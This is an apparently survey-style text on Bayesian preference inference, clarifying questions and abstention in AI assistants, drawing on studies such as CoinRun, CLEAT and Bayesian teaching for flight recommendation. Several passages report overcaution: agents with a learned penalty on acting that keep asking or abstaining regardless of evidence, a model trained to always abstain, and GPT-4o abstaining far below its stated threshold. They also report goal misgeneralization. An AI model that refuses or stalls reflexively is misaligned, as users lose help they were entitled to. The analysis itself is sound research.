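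The number of training levels matters much less than whether they vary in the right way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin on the right, that ran past the coin when it was elsewhere. The agent got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56 per cent, so the trained agent probably collected most of those coins by accident. A second agent, which kept learning in the test levels without reward information, did go back for the coin. This remedy requires access to the new situations before mistakes there become serious.

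When designers can't anticipate the difference, the agent might detect that its situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) proposes this for CoinRun. A Bayesian forecaster can detect unfamiliar situations by monitoring its own loss. With the two training coins, it should lose about 73 bits over 100 tosses, give or take 8. On a fair coin it loses about 125, a clear sign that neither hypothesis is right. But the forecaster can become confident in a wrong hypothesis well before this warning arrives. After three heads and a tail, it already assigns 94 per cent probability to one of the training coins, and that result is too common in training to raise suspicion.

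Detection also fails completely if an unfamiliar user behaves like a familiar one. User C sorts her files exactly as a user who wants the folder gone would, so the assistant can't tell from her behaviour that she is different before it deletes the folder. It asks her before deleting it only if its prior allows for users like her.

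## When a trained agent asks or holds back, is uncertainty the reason?

A trained assistant may ask before deleting a folder because it is unsure what the user wants, because it has learned to ask at a certain cue, or because it is reluctant to act at all.

### Three sources of caution

A wide posterior gives substantial probability to hypotheses that call for different actions. An agent with one asks because the answer could change what it does. A learned cue is a feature of the input that accompanied successful questions in training, such as the number of files seen, the only feature the imitator in the disk example uses. A general penalty on acting makes an agent hold back regardless of the evidence. It might arise if training punished unrequested actions harshly or gave a bonus for every question.

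The table shows what each source predicts in the disk example, where a wrong deletion normally has a penalty of 20 and a question has a penalty of 1.

| Change | Wide posterior | Learned cue (number of files) | Penalty on acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| User discards more files | Stops asking after two | Stops asking after two | Keeps asking |
| Penalty for a wrong deletion rises to 200 | Stops asking after four | Stops asking after two | Keeps asking |
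| Cost of a question rises to 3 | Stops asking after one | Stops asking after two | Keeps asking unless the cost exceeds the penalty on acting, then never asks |

Real agents may mix these sources. Suppose an assistant tracks P(A) correctly but also has a penalty k for deleting without permission. It asks rather than acts when 20(1 − p) + k is greater than the penalty for asking. If k is 2 and the penalty for asking is 1, it asks even when it is certain. If the penalty for asking is 3, it asks until p reaches 0.95, exactly like an agent with k = 0 and an asking penalty of 1. An observer who didn't know the penalty for asking couldn't tell the last two agents apart, and with a trained network this penalty is often unknown.

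### Bayesian agents and the unknown

A correct posterior does not always make an agent cautious. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes risk, where an agent can compute the probabilities of the outcomes, from ambiguity, where it can't, but a Bayes-optimal agent treats the two alike.

Uncertainty can make an agent bolder. Suppose an agent may draw one marble from either of two boxes. Every marble in the left box is worth 0. The marbles in the right box are all worth the same amount, but their colour is new to the agent. If its prior makes values of −1, 0 and +1 equally likely, the expected value is 0 and the agent is indifferent between the boxes. If it may draw twice, it prefers to start with the unfamiliar box, because it can draw there again after a +1 and switch to the left box otherwise, for an average total of 1/3. The disk assistant, by contrast,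 asks only because a question that loses little reward may prevent a large loss.

People tend to avoid ambiguous bets, and a pessimistic prior doesn't explain why. Suppose someone can bet on a box with a known mix of red and green marbles or on one with an unknown mix. When green wins, she chooses the known box. If she chose it because she thought the other box was mostly red, she should switch when red wins. The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued that people stay with the known box even then.

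An ambiguity-averse agent can behave this way by keeping several priors and rating each action by the worst of its expected rewards:

V(a) = min over priors P of Σ P(θ | D) · R(a; θ)

Suppose, for example, that the disk assistant considers priors of both 0.5 and 0.8 for hypothesis A. After two discarded files, the posteriors are 0.9 and 0.973. At the lower posterior, asking is worth 8 and deleting the folder is worth 7, so the assistant asks, whereas a Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.8 deletes the folder. After a third discarded file, even the lower posterior is 0.964, and both agents delete the folder. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this effect as learning reducing ambiguity to risk.

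Ordinary meta-training rewards only the expected return, so it leads towards the ambiguity-neutral agent. To get an agent that isn't ambiguity-neutral, Grau-Moya and colleagues changed what it experiences in training. They trained 20 networks, with different random starting weights, to choose between two urns of white, red and green marbles worth 0, −1 and +1. The networks produced similar estimates for these colours but different estimates for new ones, because training had not fixed their estimates for colours it didn't include. A further network, the meta-policy, then learned to choose an urn using only the average and spread of the 20 networks' estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which were not in the 20 networks' training. The test used yellow marbles, which were new to every network.

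When blue marbles had carried a negative reward, the agent avoided the ambiguous urn more often as the number of yellow marbles in it grew, but it chose that urn more often when blue marbles had carried a positive reward. The same happened in a small grid world where the agent collected marbles. The cautious agent picked up fewer marbles of an unfamiliar colour, and also slightly fewer of the familiar green ones, which were good.

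This caution is a learned response to disagreement among the networks, so it extends to colours that nobody anticipated. Whether disagreement leads to caution or boldness depends entirely on how earlier surprises turned out. One could also call the agent Bayesian at a higher level, since it estimates the payoff of unfamiliar colours from the one unfamiliar colour it has tried. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that a meta-policy that also received the marbles as direct input might learn to ignore the 20 networks, and would then be useless in a truly new situation.

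### Caution without unfamiliar examples

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to act cautiously without showing it anything unfamiliar in training. The agent sees a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. It can instead choose an eleventh action, which represents asking for help and always gives a reward of 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters.

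Asking for help earns a certain reward of 0.25. An agent that considered all ten digits equally likely would expect only 0.1 from a guess, so it should ask for help even without any aversion to ambiguity. But an agent that relied on a single trained network asked for help on less than 2 per cent of the clothing pictures. A single network extrapolates from digits to clothing, and the agent guesses if the network wrongly estimates a reward above 0.25 for even one of the ten digits.

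The researchers therefore trained 2,000 networks to predict the reward and used them as an approximate posterior over reward functions. In the most cautious version, the planner repeatedly drew 20 of these functions and improved the policy against the worst one. With separate planning for each picture, the agent asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothing pictures and 68 per cent of the letters, but only 2 per cent of new digits. The letters it treated as digits were ones that looked like digits, such as "o" and "s".

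Two variants give better evidence that uncertainty caused the caution. In one, a signal showed whether help was available, and rewards and penalties were larger for some digits than for others. The cautious agents often chose help when it was available, but never when it wasn't, and then picked digits with smaller penalties instead. A fixed habit of asking would not have produced this switch. In the other variant, a simulated car had met obstacles only in the ditches beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the others almost always drove at full speed.

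The caution also depended on the planning rule, as it did for the Lavaland robot, and on the training data. When the planner chose one policy for all the pictures together, instead of planning against the worst reward function for each picture, requests for help fell to 29 per cent on clothing and 6 per cent on letters. When the networks were trained on only 1 per cent of the digits, even the most pessimistic planner did not make the agent cautious, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help always earns the same reward. The method also requires a known model of how the world responds to actions and a set of states small enough for exact calculation. An ordinary network trained on reward has neither the 2,000 reward models nor the pessimistic planner.

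### Training language models to ask

Language models usually learn to ask clarifying questions by practising on simulated users. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with rewards for both when and what to ask. The assistants in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead reason explicitly about the value of a question.

A question can be informative without being useful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights by the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about her but cannot affect the choice, while asking when she must arrive can. They define a question's value as

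g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where h is the conversation so far, Q is the expected result if the agent asks question z, and V is the expected result if it carries on by itself. To estimate g, they run both versions from the same point with the same hidden user goal. A small model, the controller, learns to predict the difference without seeing the goal. Its training minimises squared error, so a perfect controller would output the question's average value over the posterior, even though the program stores no posterior.

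The value of a question depends on the agent as well as the user. A question is worth nothing to an agent that ignores the answer, and it is worth less as the agent gets better at managing without it. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller while the agent continued to train, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six test settings. They also tried choosing practice questions by how much the answers revealed about the user, but in flight booking and telecoms support this did worse than choosing without that guidance. The full method raised success on a travel task to 63.7 per cent, against 50.5 per cent for the best alternative. The trained agent kept most of that gain without the controller, succeeding 59.5 per cent of the time.

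These results are good evidence that an agent learns from outcomes which questions help. They are weaker evidence about how it responds when the stakes change, because the controller's only inputs are the conversation and the candidate question, which may not contain any information about the change.

### Patient and impatient users

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also start from the value of information. They take detailed descriptions of photographs, hide between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrite the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, a language model with 8 billion parameters, questions a simulated user who has the full description but answers only the questions asked. The assistant then writes its own description, and its reward is the share of hidden details that another model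 finds in it.

In training, the assistant had to ask one question per hidden detail. A patient user answered every question. An impatient user stopped answering after a random number of questions, about two thirds of them on average. The table gives the percentage of hidden details recovered in 78 test cases. In the last row, the assistant could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details and could stop at any point.

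| Test condition | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 |
| Fixed number, patient user | 27.7 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Fixed number, impatient user | about 28 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| Free to stop, impatient user | about 13 | 61.9 | 57.7 |

Training made little difference when the assistant could not ask questions, so the improvement came from the conversation rather than from better guessing. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage with such users, but it did affect how soon the assistant stopped asking. When the user was patient and the assistant could choose when to stop, the assistant trained with patient users asked an average of 1.9 fewer questions than when the number was fixed, and the one trained with impatient users asked 4.8 fewer. Both recovered less as a result.

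This early stopping does not follow from the value of information. The reward did not penalize questions, so an agent calculating their value would have kept asking while any useful question remained. The stopping looks more like a habit carried over from short conversations. However, neither assistant had practised deciding when to stop, so the result shows a side effect of training rather than a stopping rule that the reward had selected.

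### Value of information or the simulator's habits?

There are good reasons to think the questions track something valuable. If the assistant uses the answers well, the reward is the combined value of its questions plus whatever it could have guessed without them. The questions also helped real people. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 participants try to reproduce a reference image with the untrained assistant and with the one trained on patient users. With the trained assistant, participants answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9, finished sooner, and improved their final descriptions' similarity to the reference description about twice as much. An assistant that had learned only to exploit quirks of the simulator should not have produced these gains.

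Still, some of what the assistant learned may be specific to the simulator. The program hid important details more often than unimportant ones, so the assistant could learn what tends to be missing from such requests. The simulated user's patience also depended on the number of questions, not their length. With the same number of questions, the trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and the answers were longer too. After adjustment for the number of questions and the length of questions and answers, the advantage from training was 6 to 17 percentage points.

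We cannot tell from this experiment whether the assistant weighs how much a detail matters, because the reward gave every hidden detail equal credit. A question's value therefore depended almost entirely on its chance of uncovering a detail the assistant could not guess. This may also explain why impatient users taught the assistant so little, since asking the most valuable question first matters less when most good questions are worth about the same. A more informative experiment would keep the request fixed and change what the image is for. In the researchers' example, a picture of a family at breakfast might be meant for a furniture catalogue, which makes the table more important than the food.

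### Declining to answer when the rules change

Tests of abstention, where a model declines to answer a factual question, do vary the stakes. They concern a model's confidence in its answers rather than its beliefs about what a user wants, but the decision has the same form. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told language models that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. A model that maximizes its expected score answers only when its probability of being correct is above t.

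The 12 model versions in the main test had 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold t at 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the higher threshold also made the models abstain less. On up to 40 per cent of questions, one version made decisions that no fixed belief could justify, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. This is what we would expect if the models had learned to treat the wording of the instruction as a cue to abstain.

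Poor estimates of confidence don't fully explain the failure. In a separate test, Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked them whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. Training can also produce something like a general penalty on acting. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could produce a model that always abstained.

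Larger models do better. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by never answering. The best evidence that uncertainty plays a part comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four large models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, measured the models' confidence, and then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention about ten times more strongly than the other predictors they tested, which included features of a question's topic and wording that the models might have learned to use as cues.

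The researchers also changed the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing them towards those typical of high confidence made the model abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more. But the researchers found this direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. The direction may therefore reflect the model's readiness to abstain as well as its confidence.

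In a final test, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and abstain if the rating fell below a stated threshold. Abstention rose with the threshold, perhaps partly because the instructions spelled out each step. But GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of the questions even when the threshold was only 10 per cent. If one of four options is certain to be right, the most likely one has a probability of at least 25 per cent. A model with consistent beliefs would therefore abstain at a 10 per cent threshold only if it suspected that every option was wrong. GPT-4o's behaviour resembles that of the mixed disk assistant, which tracks P(A) but also has a penalty on acting.

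## How close do language models come to an ideal Bayesian assistant?

Tests of abstention measure a model's confidence in its own answers. Measuring how well it infers what a user wants requires a task that is simple enough to solve exactly with Bayes' rule but that a language model can do in ordinary conversation. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified flight-booking task.

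### The flight recommendation task

A language model assists a simulated user for five rounds. In each round it sees three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, and recommends one. The user says whether the recommendation is right and names the flight she prefers, but never explains her preferences. The instructions tell the model not to say it needs more information, so the task tests whether it can infer preferences from choices but not whether it can decide when to ask. *Value of Information (2026)* adapts the task for assistants that can first ask the user a multiple-choice question.

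The reward parameters θ are four weights, one for each feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means the user prefers low values, such as a low price. The simulator scales each feature from 0 to 1, and the user chooses the flight with the highest weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues exclude the user who is indifferent to everything, which leaves 624 possible users. After each round, they measure the assistant's accuracy on 100 new sets of three flights, without giving it feedback on them.

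The ideal Bayesian assistant starts by giving all 624 possible users the same probability. Simulated users make no mistakes, so the likelihood of a choice is 1 if a given θ would lead to it and 0 if not. Each update therefore removes the hypotheses that conflict with the choice and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The assistant then averages the reward weights of the remaining hypotheses and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average. Because the reward is a weighted sum, this flight also has the highest expected reward.

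A version with only duration and price has 24 possible users, few enough to work through by hand. Suppose flight A has a duration of 0.2 and a price of 0.7, flight B has 0.5 and 0.6, and flight C has 0.1 and 1.0. The user chooses A over B, which is slightly cheaper but much longer, and over C, which is slightly shorter but much more expensive. Only four of the 24 users would choose A, so each of them now has a probability of 1/4. All four prefer short, cheap flights, and their average weight is −0.75 for duration and −0.75 for price.

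In the next round, flight D has a duration of 0.3 and a price of 0.6, flight E has a duration of 0.5 and a price of 0.3, and flight F has a duration of 0.9 and a price of 0.2. The table gives their rewards.

| Duration weight | Price weight | Flight D | Flight E | Flight F | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.80 | −1.10 | E |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.60 | −0.65 | −1.00 | D |
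| −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.65 | E |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.55 | E |
| Average: −0.75 | Average: −0.75 | −0.675 | −0.60 | −0.825 | |

The ideal assistant recommends E. If the user cares twice as much about duration as about price, she replies that E is wrong and she prefers D. E was the best recommendation the evidence allowed, and her answer leaves only one hypothesis.

### Models and people without special training

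Qiu and colleagues tested eight language models without training them on the task. They also asked 720 people to play the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations. Guessing at random would score 33%.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
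| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 |

The three smallest models barely improved after the first round, although each further choice contained new evidence. Llama 3 70B showed the clearest improvement, gaining 13 points, more than the human participants did. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model gained more. The smallest models' limited improvement is therefore weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

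Without training, models often rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*). This amounts to having a strong prior and hardly updating it. Consistent with this, the untrained Gemma 2 9B did worse with users whose preference weights were further from its prior. People used a similar shortcut. In one example, most people kept recommending the cheapest flight to a user who cared about departure time and, less strongly, duration.

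Gemma 2 9B improved little when Qiu and colleagues let it reason step by step, gave it the flights as plain numbers, or extended the conversation to 30 rounds. When they described the ideal assistant's posterior to it in words, it still chose the right flight only 38 per cent of the time. So as well as inferring poorly, it often failed to turn a correct posterior into a recommendation.

### Teaching with guesses or with answers

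The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, continuing their training on example conversations. They generated ten conversations for each of the 624 users and tried two versions of the assistant's lines.

In oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples knows θ and always recommends the flight the user will choose. In Bayesian teaching, the examples contain the ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives each model's accuracy after rounds 1 and 5.

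| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

Both kinds of teaching produced models that kept improving as they saw more choices, and Bayesian teaching brought Gemma and Llama to within six points of the ideal assistant. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) retested the fine-tuned Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained with Bayesian teaching matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the one trained with oracle teaching.

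Two control experiments rule out simple explanations for why Gemma learns more from the ideal assistant than from the oracle. To test whether wrong answers help merely by preventing the model from memorising its examples, Qiu and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong ones. Gemma then reached only 45 per cent, so the ideal assistant's mistakes are useful because they are good guesses. To test whether the ideal assistant's correct prior explains the result, they gave the assistant a prior opposite to Gemma's own expectations. Gemma still reached 66 per cent, which is below the 76 per cent it reached with the correct prior but above its score after oracle teaching.

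Even the best of these models only approximates the ideal assistant. When the researchers chose flight comparisons that would reveal more about the user, the ideal assistant became almost perfect, while the fine-tuned models improved only up to a point. The test flights were new, but the test users had the same 624 sets of weights as the users in the training conversations, so these scores do not show how the models would handle a θ that was absent from training.

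### Why the signals differ

Fine-tuning minimises log-loss, so we can use the theorem about the best forecaster to work out what perfect training on each signal would produce. In Bayesian teaching, the assistant recommends E in every training conversation where the user has chosen A and now sees D, E and F, so the best-scoring model gives E a probability of 1. In oracle teaching, the assistant recommends E in three quarters of these conversations and D in the rest, so the best-scoring model gives E a probability of 0.75 and D 0.25. Bayesian teaching therefore trains the model to recommend the option with the highest expected utility, while oracle teaching trains it to predict the probability that the user will choose each option.

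Qiu and colleagues test a model's most probable answer, so both of these perfectly trained models would recommend E. They would recommend different flights when a minority of the likely users has much stronger preferences than the majority. Suppose three flights differ only in price, and the posterior gives a probability of 0.6 to a price weight of 0.5 and 0.4 to a weight of −1. The average weight is −0.1, so the ideal assistant recommends the cheapest flight, although the user will probably choose the most expensive one. A model that had learned the user's choices perfectly would recommend the most expensive flight and match the user's choice more often.

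The ideal assistant maximises expected reward, but accuracy counts matches with the user's choice. Its score is therefore not strictly an upper limit on accuracy, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as the best performance any system could achieve. In theory, oracle teaching should be at least as accurate as the ideal assistant, so its poor results must come from what the models managed to learn from 6,240 conversations.

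The most likely reason is that the oracle's recommendations depend on information that isn't in the conversation. A long history rarely occurs twice, so the model usually trains on only one recommendation for it. That recommendation is E three-quarters of the time and D, which the evidence does not favour, a quarter of the time. The ideal assistant's recommendation depends only on the flights and the user's earlier choices, which are all in the conversation, so every example follows the same rule. For the choice between D, E and F, the lowest average loss a model can reach is 0.81 bits under oracle teaching and zero under Bayesian teaching.

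Oracle teaching also gives the model no practice in using corrections, because the oracle is never wrong and the user never has to correct it. In the test, the models make many mistakes and receive corrections. This lack of practice may account for part of the gap, but the experiment with random mistakes suggests that examples of corrections are not enough when the recommendations are unreliable.

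Bayesian teaching has a drawback for an assistant that is supposed to ask when it is unsure. The example recommendation is E whether the ideal assistant was nearly certain or saw almost no difference between the flights, so a model that copied it perfectly would show no doubt in its output. In practice, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that Gemma spread its probabilities more evenly across the flights when the ideal assistant's choice was less clear. The correlation was 0.61 after Bayesian teaching and 0.30 after oracle teaching. This may partly reflect how hard close decisions are to learn. Finding out whether the model also holds beliefs about the weights requires looking at its activations.

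Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that inferring preferences and acting on them are partly separate skills. They trained Gemma to state the preferences θ that the ideal assistant considered most probable, but not to recommend flights. Gemma's own recommendations were correct 55 per cent of the time, while those that a separate program computed from Gemma's stated preferences were correct 79 per cent of the time. Training Gemma on both tasks raised the accuracy of its own recommendations to 78 per cent.

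### New features, hotels and shopping

Qiu and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on other tasks without further training, in case the models had learned a trick that works only for these flights. They varied the number of flight features from two to eight, adding features such as checked bags that the training conversations never mentioned. As features are added, the number of possible users grows exponentially and the task gets harder, even for the ideal assistant. The fine-tuned models lost only a moderate amount of accuracy relative to the ideal assistant.

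The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but the features are distance to the city centre, price, rating and amenities. Web shopping differs more, because the model reads titles and descriptions of real products and has to work out that a user wants, for example, a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Nobody has written an ideal assistant for this task, because users could want too many different things. As a benchmark, the researchers trained other copies of the models directly on shopping conversations. The table gives the percentages after five rounds.

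| Task and model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels, Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping, Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

For hotels, the models are compared with the ideal assistant. The study's best evidence that they learned something general is the transfer to shopping, because a rule about durations and prices is useless for choosing shirts. However, the advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching was not statistically significant for Qwen. Some of the improvement may come from a more basic skill, such as paying attention to the user's earlier choices at all. Gemma was 13 points better than its untrained version after a single choice, and that lead grew to only 19 points after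 four more.

### When the users are people

In a more realistic test, 500 people stated their own preferences and then chose flights for five rounds. The untrained models did well from the start, because most people want cheap flights and a good guess often works, but they did not improve. The models with Bayesian teaching improved and were consistently more accurate than those with oracle teaching, but they outperformed the untrained models in only some model families.

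The ideal assistant and the models trained with Bayesian teaching did worse with people than with simulated users, because people chose the flight that best fitted their stated preferences only about 60 per cent of the time. These models were more accurate than the ideal assistant they had learned from, both with people and with simulated users who chose a wrong flight between 10 and 60 per cent of the time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic programs.

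But much of this advantage may come from the ideal assistant's likelihood, which assumes that users never make mistakes. The assistant is therefore ideal only for the simulated users it was designed for. If the user in the two-feature example had carelessly picked B in the first round, the assistant would have permanently ruled out her true weights. An explicit assistant whose likelihood allows for errors, such as the exp(β × value) model, would not rule out a hypothesis after one mistake.

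### Preferences that depend on the context

The flight task gives each user a single fixed θ, but people often want different things in different contexts. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants a paper to focus on classical methods when she writes with one colleague and on computational methods when writing with another. The benchmark contains 756 histories of conversations between a simulated user and a chat assistant. In each conversation, the user mentions the context, then reveals what she wants indirectly, by criticising the assistant's drafts. After eight conversations, the user makes a new request, and the model has to infer which preference applies.

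Kim and colleagues split the true preference and the inferred one into separate requirements and compared the two lists. Precision is the share of inferred requirements that are correct, recall is the share of true requirements that the model inferred, and the F1 score combines the two. They tested Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash Thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 55.8 out of 100.

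Much of the difficulty was in choosing the right evidence. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the conversations involving the relevant preference, its score rose to 76.3. They also examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, and 86 per cent used a preference from the wrong context. Half of Llama 3.1 405B's worst answers instead relied on the new request or on common sense and ignored what the user had revealed earlier.

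The models also gave the most weight to recent conversations. Most of them did better when a user had changed her mind than when she held opposite preferences in two contexts. A Bayesian assistant that allowed for changes of mind would also give more weight to recent evidence, but doing so is a mistake when the latest conversation was about a different context.

CUPID has no exact posterior for comparison, so an F1 score of 55.8 doesn't measure how far the model was from the best possible inference. Human annotators checked that the conversations expressed the relevant preferences, so the models had the evidence they needed. The models also used preferences well once they knew them. On a scale from 1 to 10, DeepSeek-R1's replies scored 7.68 when it had to infer the preference and 9.66 when the researchers stated it. By contrast, the untrained Gemma 2 9B recommended the wrong flights even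 when given the correct posterior.

### Frontier models and remembered preferences

The flight experiments used models well behind the frontier of late 2026. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would benefit larger models or models trained to reason in words. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence about current models, but on a later step of the decision. It tells the model what the user prefers, so the model doesn't have to infer it, and tests whether the model applies the preference only when the situation calls for it.

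The benchmark consists of 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same remembered preference, which the user still holds, but the right answer differs between them. In one example, the remembered preference is that the user drinks no coffee except single-origin coffee poured by hand, and she asks what to buy at a market stall. She has plenty of credit on her wristband in one situation and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other. In the notation of assistance games, the preference parameter θ is the same in both situations but the state s differs, so a different action can have the highest reward R(s, a; θ).

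Lu and colleagues had the models first choose from four prepared replies, then write their own replies to the same requests. The table gives percentages of pairs.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Used the preference in both written replies | Wrote suitable replies in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
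| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

Most models could often pick the suitable reply from a prepared set, but when they wrote their own, they used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs. The range was almost the same when Lu and colleagues counted only the pairs in which the model had chosen correctly both times. For example, when the user's credit was low, Claude Opus 5 chose ordinary coffee from the prepared replies, but in its own reply it told her to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

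These written replies look more like the result of a rule, "follow any relevant preference in memory", than of weighing what the user would want in each situation. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a remembered preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it. The prepared replies may have helped by making it obvious that the models could set the preference aside.

The exact percentages warrant caution. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait, so Claude's advice is not obviously wrong. Two people checked a revised sample of 200 pairs and almost always agreed about when the preference should apply, but another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded the written replies. It counted a reply as using the preference even if the influence was only implicit. The results also exclude replies that offered both a preference-based option and a general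 one without choosing between them. An assistant that was unsure whether the preference applied might sensibly reply this way, so the results provide little evidence about how models handle that doubt.

A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true but not applicable, helped somewhat. The share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written replies fell from 71 to 54 per cent, and the share in which both replies were suitable rose from 17.9 to 26.8 per cent. The five models that completed this test still used the preference in both replies in 54 to 85.5 per cent of pairs.

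## Which behavioural tests can tell inference from imitation?

Behaving like an ideal assistant on one task is weak evidence of inference, because a learned habit may produce the same behaviour. A more revealing test changes one quantity in the problem and checks whether the assistant's behaviour changes by the amount Bayes' rule requires. In the disk-tidying example, a tester can change the order of the evidence, its reliability, the prior or the stakes. A tester can also check whether the assistant's beliefs drift in a predictable direction.

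### Changing one thing at a time

Evidence is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its probability under any hypothesis. The user's sorting decisions are exchangeable because each decision is independent of the others under both A and B. An assistant that treats "discarded, kept" differently from "kept, discarded" is therefore not acting on the posterior alone. The test doesn't apply if the user may change her mind, because her latest choices are then better evidence of what she wants now.

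How much a discarded file should change the assistant's belief depends on the file's likelihood ratio, the probability that she discards it under A divided by the probability under B. The ratio is 3 in the original example. If the assistant learns that she discards files with probability 0.9 under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and discarded files should not change its belief. If she discards files with probability 0.3 under A and 0.9 under B, one discarded file should lower P(A) from 0.8 to 0.57. The ratios multiply, so one file with a ratio of 9 should count as much as two files with a ratio of 3.

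A tester can also tell the assistant that the user wants only half of such folders deleted. This lowers the prior odds of A from 4:1 to 1:1, so it should divide the posterior odds by four whatever files the assistant has seen. The assistant should then wait for three discarded files, instead of two, before it deletes the folder without asking.

The assistant should also give up more reward for information as the harm from a wrong deletion grows, up to a limit. After one discarded file, P(A) is 12/13, so an answer from the user prevents a wrong deletion with probability 1/13. That answer is worth 1.54 if the harm is 20 and 7.69 if it is 100. Once the harm exceeds 120, an assistant that couldn't ask would leave the folder alone. The answer is then worth 9.23 however great the harm, because its only use is to reveal that deleting is safe.

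Varying the harm can also show whether an assistant is uncertain or simply reluctant to act. The earlier assistant with a penalty k for deleting without permission will give up at most L(1 − p) + k in reward to get an answer, where L is the harm and p is its belief in A. Raising L from 20 to 40 increases this maximum by 20(1 − p) whatever k is, so p can be calculated from the increase. This works as long as the assistant would still rather delete the folder than do nothing.

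### Beliefs that should not drift

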